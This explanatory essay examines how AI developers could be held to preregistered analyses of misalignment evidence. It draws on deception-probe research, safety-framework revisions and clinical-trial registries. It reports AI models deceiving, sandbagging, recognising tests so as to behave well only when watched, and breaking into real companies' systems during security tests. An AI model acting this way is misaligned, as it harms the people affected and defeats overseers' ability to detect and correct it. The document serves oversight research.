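# Who could hold AI developers to registered analyses of misalignment evidence, and how could they enforce them?

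## What is a registered analysis, and why does it need a custodian?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test each new model before releasing it. They test partly for misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, possibly while hiding it. The company that runs the tests also makes money from the model, so it has a reason to interpret an alarming result favorably.

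A registered analysis is a written plan, fixed before anyone sees the results, that specifies what the developer will measure, how it will analyse the measurements and which result will count as evidence of misalignment. A plan in the developer's own files does little good, because the developer can lose or edit it. The plan therefore needs a custodian, a party other than the developer's own team that keeps it and can prove its wording and date. The model for this is medicine, where researchers have registered clinical trials for decades.

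### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the model

The more familiar evidence of misalignment is behavioural. Testers put a model in a simulated situation, such as an office where it could cheat or sabotage a task, and record what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls such tests "still nascent" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It reasons that establishing whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance is harder than establishing whether it can.

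Behavioural tests also have a known weakness, in that a model may recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report that accompanies its release), Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness of being evaluated, and noted that the model does not always mention this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

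Researchers therefore also look inside the language model, which turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. These carry information that never reaches the output. The usual tool for reading them is a probe, a simple classifier trained on them to detect something such as deception. To build one, researchers collect honest and deceptive transcripts, record the model's activations on each, and fit a classifier that gives any new transcript a score. They then choose a threshold above which a transcript is flagged as deceptive. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one honest transcript in a hundred is flagged.

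In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on two versions of a model that both deny having the same hidden goal, only one of them truthfully. With the models' reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell which version is lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

### Why internal evidence has several readings

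A score above the threshold still needs interpreting. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Other behavior can look the same. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be following a trained reflex, and a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part. A prompt may also have changed what the model believes, in which case its false statement is honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these ambiguities by targeting only "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, whatever the motive. Smith and colleagues had considered this approach and expected it to face mostly similar problems, because someone must still decide what the model believes.

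The data used to fit a probe can also leave it unclear what the probe tracks. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a model should tell a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the answer the game calls for are always identical, so a probe fitted only on those conversations might be tracking either one. On a model that lied to rivals every time, such a probe scored 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. This suggests that the model still represented the truth, though the first score alone could be read as a sign that it had stopped. The game is artificial, since the prompt states the secret outright, but the same ambiguity can arise whenever two possible labels always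 match in the fitting data.

Probes also fire on things that have nothing to do with deception. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of researchers built models that secretly underperformed, and a second team tried to identify them. Probe scores rose strongly on one model that was underperforming. But the probes also fired on two other models that the first team had given odd habits, overusing double negatives and repeating the options of multiple-choice questions. The second team noticed this but found no clean way to correct for it.

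So a developer who wants a mild interpretation of the evidence will often find a defensible one. The same record can also support a more serious interpretation. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first attributed the incidents to something closer to operational failure, because the models had described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. After a longer study, which included internal evidence, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and the conduct reckless. It also wrote that its interpretability results (measurements of model internals) "leave more room for interpretation" than the models' written reasoning.

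An outside reader who sees the evidence only after it has been produced may not be much of a safeguard. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) found that audit reports cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence when the auditor had genuine internal evidence, and 9.65 when the experimenters had shuffled its relevance. If people or programs will cite internal evidence almost regardless of whether it bears on the case, they should agree on what it would mean before it exists.

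### Registration, amendments and deviations

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes registration as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before data collection. The case for it is stronger with AI models than with human subjects, because rerunning an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in such things as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no effect, or the reverse of the human pattern. Someone who published only one version could have reported any of these results as a clean finding, and readers would not have known about the other 2,429 versions.

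A developer can have good reasons to change its registered plan. An amendment is a dated change to the plan, recorded before anyone sees the results it affects. A deviation is any difference between the registered plan and what the developer did or reported. For example, a developer that finds a broken test scenario and replaces it before the run, with a dated note, has made an amendment. Removing the scenario after looking at the scores is a deviation, even if the scenario was broken. A deviation isn't necessarily wrongdoing, but somebody should ask the developer to explain it.

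### An invented example

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A developer registers a plan to run a deception probe, set to a 1% false-alarm rate, on 2,000 transcripts of its new model working as an agent (carrying out long tasks with software tools). If every transcript is honest, the probe should flag about 20 by chance. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation, is the square root of 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 4.4. Under the plan, more than 35 flags will count as evidence of deception. Chance alone would produce that many less than once in a thousand tries.

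The result is 52.

The developer then looks through the transcripts and drops 400 in which the model seemed to suspect a test, arguing that a model that thinks it is being tested does not behave as it normally would. Those 400 transcripts contain 24 of the flags. That leaves 28 flags, and the developer reports a result "below the line".

| Transcripts | Number | Flags expected by chance | Flags found | Standard deviations above chance |
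|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as registered | 2,000 | 20 | 52 | 7.2 |
| Kept | 1,600 | 16 | 28 | 3.0 |
| Dropped | 400 | 4 | 24 | 10 |

The threshold of 35 flags was set for a sample of 2,000. In a sample of 1,600, chance should produce 16 flags, with a standard deviation of about 4. The 28 flags found are therefore about three standard deviations above the expected number, and a count that high would occur by chance roughly once in 250 tries. If the developer had reduced the threshold in proportion to the sample, it would have been exactly 28, so the result is borderline and does not amount to an all-clear.

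The probe flagged 6% of the dropped transcripts, six times the chance rate. The model may deceive more when it suspects a test, which would be more worrying than the original 52. Or the probe may react to talk about tests, much as the probes in the auditing game reacted to double negatives. The developer may sincerely believe the second explanation, and may be right. A rule excluding transcripts where the model suspected a test could have been a sensible part of the plan. But the developer wrote the rule after seeing the 52. It also decided which transcripts showed suspicion, and that is hard to check because models do not always say what they suspect.

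The arithmetic assumes that flags are independent and that the 1% rate, measured on other honest transcripts, holds for these. If many transcripts share a scenario, flags will cluster and chance variation will be larger than 4.4. Probes at strict settings also miss many deceptive transcripts. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe set to a 1% false-alarm rate per turn of the conversation caught only 18.9% of the transcripts with falsification, compared with 56.8% at a 2% rate. If the invented probe were that insensitive, 32 flags above chance could represent well over a hundred deceptive transcripts.

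### The six jobs of a custodian

Someone who wanted to hold this developer to its plan would need several distinct things done:

1. Fix the text, so that nobody can later change "2,000 transcripts" or "more than 35".
2. Prove the date, so that everyone can see the plan came before the results.
3. Keep the plan sealed while publication would spoil the test or expose secrets, and then publish it.
4. Run the analysis, or re-run it on the original data.
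5. Judge deviations, here the removal of the 400 transcripts.
6. Attach consequences to the judgement.

Different bodies may do different jobs. A timestamping service can prove when an analysis was registered without any knowledge of probes. Re-running the analysis requires access to the model's activations, which developers guard closely. Judging the 400 transcripts requires statistical skill and some knowledge of how models refer to tests. Imposing consequences requires power over the developer, which a research group may not have.

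The early jobs take little effort and achieve little by themselves. If the text had been fixed, dated and published, any reader could have seen that the developer promised 2,000 transcripts and reported on 1,600. But nobody outside the company could have learned that the missing 400 contained 24 flags unless the developer disclosed it or someone else had the data.

### How rare registration is in AI safety

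Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". This is one researcher's reading of the literature, not a count, but others describe a similar gap. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, found no generally established protocol for AI evaluations beyond developers' own practices, and proposed one with a registration step. They point out that commercial developers have a strong incentive to present their systems well, and that recent system cards give very little information about whether developers ran tests they didn't report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes more generally that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A few tools have begun to appear, such as *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme whose checklist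 includes an item on whether a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan preceded the evaluation.

Gringras's own study is one of the exceptions. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside "scaffolds", software that breaks up a task for a model or has a second copy criticise its work. Gringras registered the plan on the Open Science Framework, a public site where researchers lodge dated plans, and published a log of nine departures from it. In four of these, the work was eventually done as registered. The others included a different statistical model, a configuration error that halved the permitted answer length in the scaffolded runs, and a sixth AI model added to the original five. Gringras added a new benchmark in an addendum after realising that one set of registered questions did not measure safety. Gringras also excluded 2,696 of the 62,808 records and accounted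 for each one.

Even a willing researcher with no product to sell ended up with a page of deviations. A custodian would usually be wrong to treat a deviation as cheating, but accepting every deviation would be no use in the case of the 400 transcripts.

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a post from his time in the SERI MATS training programme for alignment researchers, Aaron Scher sketched a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. He hoped it would stop researchers from repeating one another's failures, and that automated researchers might one day use the accumulated null results to forecast how AI systems behave. But he concluded that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea". A failed experiment teaches little unless competent people ran it, so somebody would have to review the entries,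 and good reviewers have more valuable uses for their time. The scheme also needed wide support from researchers, who might not think it worth the effort to write up negative results for a venue their colleagues did not respect. Some work would stay private. Some results would be dangerous to publish, and outsiders would learn something even from a registered study that never appeared. Scher preferred smaller steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

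Scher was thinking of a whole research community and its unpublished failures. A scheme for a handful of large developers would need far fewer participants and reviewers, so the objections about cost and support are somewhat weaker. The objections about private work and dangerous results remain just as strong, because a plan for catching a deceptive model may describe exactly what the model should avoid doing to escape detection, and a developer will not post that publicly before the test.

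## How can a bad finding be explained away?

Registering an analysis takes effort and may expose secrets, so it is worth doing only if commercial interest affects how companies interpret their own results. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where companies have long paid for trials of products they sell, and researchers have compared those trials with other trials.

### Sponsorship and drug studies

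Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, covers 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding sources. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

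Companies may pay for trials of products that already look promising, so those two figures don't prove that anyone skewed an interpretation. A more relevant finding is that the conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to agree with the studies' own results (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Only six papers measured this, so the evidence is weak, but it is the closest anyone has come to measuring the problem directly.

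Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did no worse on randomisation, follow-up of participants or selective reporting of outcomes, and somewhat better on blinding. A custodian who checked only whether a developer had run its tests competently might therefore find nothing wrong.

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that studies with industry money reported smaller benefits but more often drew conclusions in the drug's favour (18 of 19, compared with 21 of the 28 without industry money). The numbers are small, and the confidence interval for the comparison of conclusions (0.99 to 1.60) just includes no difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the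 Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found an association with funding, with results favouring the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry alone paid for and 80% of those with mixed funding.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because drug companies mostly want to show that a benefit exists, while a developer testing for misalignment wants to show that a harm doesn't. On harms, the Cochrane review had four papers and an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction. We can reasonably expect commercial interest to affect how developers interpret alarming results, but we can't estimate how much from the drug studies. The only evidence on AI developers themselves comes from individual cases.

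### Safety frameworks rewritten near their thresholds

Since 2023 the large developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will adopt when a model reaches them. A framework is much looser than a registered analysis, but it is the same kind of promise, because the company states before it has the result what it will look for and how it will respond.

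When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models were, an area where recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also added categories for models that could replicate themselves or conceal their capabilities, so the revision wasn't simply a loosening. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

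Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed more often. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, so that it no longer covered theft by "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision in its public log of changes. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Critics suspected that the company had narrowed the standard because its security did not meet the old one, though they accepted that it might have complied in ways they couldn't see. In the same month Anthropic also resolved an ambiguous result cautiously, adopting ASL-3 for Opus 4 before it was sure that the model needed it, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*.

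A larger rewrite followed in February 2026. Under the old version, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate misalignment risks and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. It said that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

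Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The new threshold is met when a model can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The affirmative case became something like a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but kept the safeguards already in place.

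Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new version. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards planned for later levels in place alone. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported the change for CNN as a response to competition and said it was unclear whether a Pentagon ultimatum to the company in the same week was related.

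Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. The old policy already contained an escape clause, and it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed because the consequences were so burdensome. They still object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

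It is hard to say whether the new threshold counts as an amendment or a deviation. Anthropic dated and published the change, and no model had officially crossed the old threshold. But Anthropic had by then assessed Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and found it hard to place them below the old threshold, so it knew those results when it wrote the new one. If a developer may amend its plan until it declares a threshold crossed, it can do so while it is unclear whether a model has crossed, which is when the developer has the most reason to amend.

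Outsiders can at least argue about this case, because Anthropic publishes a log with dates and reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, which lets a company avoid those steps without rewriting its framework.

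### When the company's interpretation may be right

Readers can compare a framework with its earlier version, but they usually see only the finished version of a system card. One critic of the Claude Opus 4 card asked whether it would have read any differently if the model had been deceptive. Anthropic had tested many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide that training. The critic argued that a company working this way will end up releasing a model that passes its tests, whether the model is well behaved, has learned to behave well only in the tested cases, or is hiding something.

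Members of the team that wrote the assessment replied that they had not trained the model against a fixed set of tests, and that they thought a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some earlier snapshot. They also said the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe, because the case for release rested on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe. These answers are reasonable, but they came after the criticism, and the company had not stated in advance in the card what it would have expected to see from a deceptive model.

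OpenAI had a similar problem after it discovered that some graders had accidentally been able to see models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A grader is a model that scores another model's results in reinforcement learning, and the scores determine what the other model learns. If graders mark down alarming thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them, and the company would then lose one of its best ways of noticing misalignment.

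OpenAI investigated, concluded that the accident had probably done little damage, and showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI's main arguments were that graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and that a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour had stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, and said that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern raised by the news.

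The rest of the concern came from possibilities the measurements were too coarse to rule out. The affected graders scored 1.5% of the training episodes of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of those episodes, and the graders penalised only the episodes that mentioned it. That would be about 15 in every million training episodes, too few for either measurement to detect, yet the model might still have learned not to state such thoughts. The reviewer estimated a probability of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed concerning statements.

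Whether the analysis was convincing also depended on how much the reader trusted OpenAI. The reviewer found it very reasonable if the missing details supported the company, but "absolutely not convincing" if the company had reported selectively. OpenAI edited its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, but did not disclose the total amount of training, which is commercially sensitive and affects how much a weak pressure can achieve.

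A company can register its plan for investigating an accident after discovering it and before running the analysis. If OpenAI had stated then what it would measure and which results would count as damage, a sceptical reader would have had less reason to wonder what it had left out.

### Changing the numbers or the label

A developer with an unwelcome result can change the threshold, the comparison group, the exclusions or the measure. It can also keep the numbers and call the behaviour something else. Honest researchers sometimes do each of these things for good reasons. All of them are possible in the invented example, where a probe flagged 52 transcripts against a limit of 35.

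The limit of 35 does not account for clustering, so it is too strict if many transcripts share a scenario. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of transcripts per scenario and ρ measures how alike they are. Suppose there are 80 scenarios with 25 transcripts each. If ρ is 0.1, the variance rises 3.4-fold and an equally strict limit would be about 48 flags, so 52 would still raise an alarm. If ρ is 0.2, the limit would be about 56, and 52 would no longer exceed it. The developer is right to make the correction, but it needs to have estimated ρ beforehand, or at least committed to a method of estimating it, because anyone who chooses ρ after seeing the 52 flags can also choose whether they raise an alarm.

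The developer could instead compare the new model with its predecessor. If the old model produced 50 flags, the new one looks hardly any worse. The comparison is fair when the question is whether a change in training did harm and there is separate evidence that the old model was sound. Without that evidence, both models may have the same fault. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

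Excluding transcripts is legitimate if the rule was written before the transcripts were scored and the person applying it can't see which ones the probe flagged. It is easy to justify excluding a run that crashed before the model did anything, but harder to justify excluding the 400 transcripts in which the model seemed to suspect a test, because suspicion and deception may occur together.

Changing the measure, known in clinical trials as outcome switching, can reverse a finding without removing any data. Gringras calculated that using keywords to recognise refusals, instead of a model acting as judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. The choice of what to count also matters. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640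 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Outsiders therefore can't work out the rate per response, which is what a user would experience. If the registered measure turns out to be broken, a developer may need a new one, and it should then report both.

Relabelling is harder to police, because the new label may be correct. The developer should have to run a test that could prove the label wrong. If the developer blames test awareness, it can make the scenarios more realistic and see whether the flags go away. Even if they do, the model still deceives when it thinks a situation is artificial, and it may think that about a real one. Anthropic's models, for example, described the internet as a simulation while breaking into real companies' systems. If the developer says the model was playing a part, it can remove the fictional character from the prompt and see whether the behaviour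 stops.

A probe fault is the easiest of these explanations to check. The developer can collect transcripts that mention tests but in which the model is known to be honest, and run the probe on them. If it flags about 6% of them, as it did with the dropped transcripts, the probe is reacting to mentions of tests, but if it flags 1%, the developer needs another explanation.

### Five analyses and one clean result

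A developer can report a clean result without tampering with any analysis if it can choose among several. Suppose a model has a real problem, and five independent analyses would each detect it 80% of the time. All five would detect it only about 33% of the time (0.8^5), so a developer that ran all five would have at least one clean result to report about 67% of the time. With ten analyses, the figure is about 89%.

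If five independent analyses each detect a problem 80% of the time, there is a 67% chance that at least one will give a clean result. Raising the detection rate to 90% only lowers that chance to 41%. However, analyses of the same transcripts are never fully independent. If the five always agreed, the chance of a clean result at the 80% detection rate would be 20%, the same as for a single analysis, so the true figure at that rate probably lies between 20% and 67%.

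The opposite rule, under which any alarm counts, would be unfair to developers. If each analysis gives a false alarm on 5% of sound models, five independent ones will raise at least one false alarm on 23% of them. A plan can avoid both problems by fixing how the results combine, for example by requiring at least three alarms out of five. Under the same assumptions, this rule would catch 94% of real problems and wrongly flag about one sound model in a thousand. Using five analyses would then strengthen the plan, provided that the developer wrote the rule in advance and reported all five.

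Choosing among snapshots of a model works in much the same way. A developer that tests snapshots until one passes gets several chances at a clean result, even if it applies the same analysis each time. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many snapshots the developer tested.

### What a plan has to fix

A custodian can prove a deviation from the plan only where the plan is precise. The table shows what the developer in the invented example could have written and what each entry would have exposed.

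| The plan fixes | Entry in the invented plan | Deviation it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One identified snapshot, and the number of earlier ones tested with the same probe | Testing a later snapshot after the first one fails |
| Data | 2,000 transcripts, 25 from each of 80 listed scenarios | Reporting on 1,600, or swapping scenarios |
| Code | The probe itself, its 1% setting, the prompts and the sampling settings | Refitting the probe after the count |
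| Exclusions | Only runs that crashed before the model acted | Dropping the 400 transcripts |
| Decision rule | More than 35 flags counts as evidence of deception, with a stated correction for clustering | Calling 28 flags "below the line" |
| Rival explanations | A probe fault is accepted only if the probe also flags at least 4% of honest transcripts that mention tests | Blaming the probe without running the check |
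| Amendments | Dated and explained before anyone opens the scores; after that, new rules apply only to new transcripts | Writing an exclusion rule after seeing the 52 |

Developers are most likely to leave out the row on rival explanations, which matters most for internal evidence. The 4% figure is arbitrary. It lies between the 1% that a sound probe should flag and the 6% found in the dropped transcripts, but a developer writing the plan before the test would have to choose a figure without knowing the 6%.

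Several existing schemes cover parts of this list. PREP-Eval, the protocol from Carro and colleagues, divides an evaluation into stages. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then register all three before running or analysing anything. They may return to an earlier stage if a choice turns out badly, and a first round of results may lead to new goals and a second round. Registration makes these changes visible, so a reader can tell whether the results influenced the goals. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the protocol could supply the requirements for an evaluation contract. A custodian could then enforce the contract instead of relying on a company's good intentions. Carro and colleagues are wary of forms that evaluators complete only after the work, which can "wash questionable practices a posteriori".

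The framework behind *Evaluation Cards* draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers. Its first part includes registering the design. Its second part covers decisions made before the run, including the scoring method, the data held back for testing, pilot runs, and precautions against a model gaming or recognising the test. But the working tool leaves out most such commitments and relies on links to outside registries, because its designers thought evaluators would not adopt a tool that asked for information they don't normally publish.

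The same project measured how much evaluators publish, using about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the score, such as the prompt template or the sampling temperature. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. Most of these are ordinary benchmark scores unrelated to misalignment, but they suggest that a custodian who tried to re-run a developer's test from its published description would usually fail.

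Kaur's paper adds the requirement that the test must be able to find the problem. Otherwise, a developer could register a plan, follow it exactly and report a clean result from a test that was far too small. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model misbehaves at some rate p and that it does so at half that rate. After n independent trials with no misbehaviour, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. With 520 prompts and p = 1%, this factor is about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. With p = 0.1%, it is 0.77, which hardly changes the odds. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials when p is 1% and 46,049 when p is 0.01%.

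Kaur wants developers to register the categories of harm, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling strategy and the criteria for a decision. Developers can set the criteria by explicitly judging how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who starts from even odds that a model is safe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should require 915 clean trials if the rate to be detected is 1%, or 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur also wants developers to claim no more than their results support, independent bodies to keep some test material secret, and independent evaluators to judge whether a test's design can support the claim made for it.

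The paper also calls for a positive control, in which the developer first tries the method on a reference model known to have the problem. For a deception probe, this could be a model trained to lie about a hidden goal. If the probe misses most of that model's lies, a clean result on the new model is little evidence that the new model is honest. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. The control may still overstate how well the method works on the new model, which may recognise the test and behave differently from the reference model.

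### Unexpected discoveries

Researchers often find misalignment by exploring without a plan. Members of the team that assessed Claude Opus 4 reported learning a lot from improvised prompts and small tests, which are much harder to document than large standard evaluations. A strict plan could discourage such work, or give a developer an excuse to ignore anything found outside the registered test.

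Rigid rules also produce trivial violations. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its scaling policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and had replaced some of the specified tasks with others it considered better. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. A custodian that treated a three-day delay as seriously as the removal of 400 transcripts would soon lose the respect of developers and probably of everyone else.

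Researchers can still explore after registering an analysis. Gringras's main results suggested that a fall in measured safety might come from a change in question format. Gringras then designed a new experiment to follow this up, froze the design before collecting the data, and labelled the work exploratory. Changing the same questions from multiple choice to open answers moved safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. This became one of the study's main findings, and readers can see that it was not part of the original plan.

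Exploratory evidence should be enough to raise a concern about misalignment, but not to dismiss an alarm raised by a registered analysis. This is harsh on developers, since anyone who reads thousands of transcripts will find something that looks sinister. Both the concern and any unplanned explanation for an alarm should therefore lead to a new registered test on new data. The developer with 52 flags could write down its rule for excluding transcripts where the model suspects a test, generate another 2,000 transcripts, and have someone who can't see the scores apply the rule. Running a model again costs little, so a developer that believes its own explanation has little reason to refuse.

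The main drawback of a second test is delay. The test takes time to design, and the developer may want to release the model that week. If the developer retrains the model in the meantime, the new transcripts will come from a different system. A plan should therefore also state whether the developer will delay the release until the second test is done.

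## What have clinical trial registries shown?

Drug companies face the same temptation as the developer with 52 flags, and medicine has spent two decades trying to hold them to plans registered in advance. Journals can refuse to publish unregistered trials, governments can fine sponsors that withhold results, and outsiders can publicly name those that break the rules. A fair amount of evidence now shows how each has worked.

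### How registration became compulsory

In 1997 a US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers state a trial's purpose, its design and the outcomes they will measure. The law covered treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, but compliance was incomplete. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes two scandals that then strengthened the case for a complete register. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that painkillers such as Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease.

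Medical journals acted before Congress did. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has refused to publish a trial in its member journals unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first participant, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* Editors can apply the rule with almost no effort, and researchers who miss the deadline can't fix this later. Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked on the registry, found that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005, as the rule took effect.

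The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 went further by covering results as well as plans. It applies to many trials of products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but not to the earliest-stage trials. The sponsor (the company, university or doctor responsible for the trial) must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, the main thing the trial set out to test.

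The law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* describes the penalties for sponsors that fail to report. A sponsor may receive a public notice, lose federal grants and pay up to $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding. If it still hasn't reported 30 days after the notice, it may owe up to $10,000 more for each further day.

For years, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The government settled this with a detailed rule in 2016, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that in February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to report results to trials from 2007 to 2017.

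### Trial results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides evidence that registration changes results. Kaplan and Irvin searched for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012, and analysed 55. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

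The success rate probably fell because researchers had to name a primary outcome in advance. A heart trial measures many things, including deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of arteries, and without that requirement researchers can promote whichever measure turned out best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If the researchers had been free to choose after seeing the data, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome.

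Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, but this should have made favourable results more common. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Because registration began for every trial at once, the comparison can't separate its effect from that of other changes around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show causation.

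The trials' dates raise another doubt. According to the study's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Their researchers must have chosen a design, and often enrolled patients, before they could register. Registration may still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced how they planned the trials.

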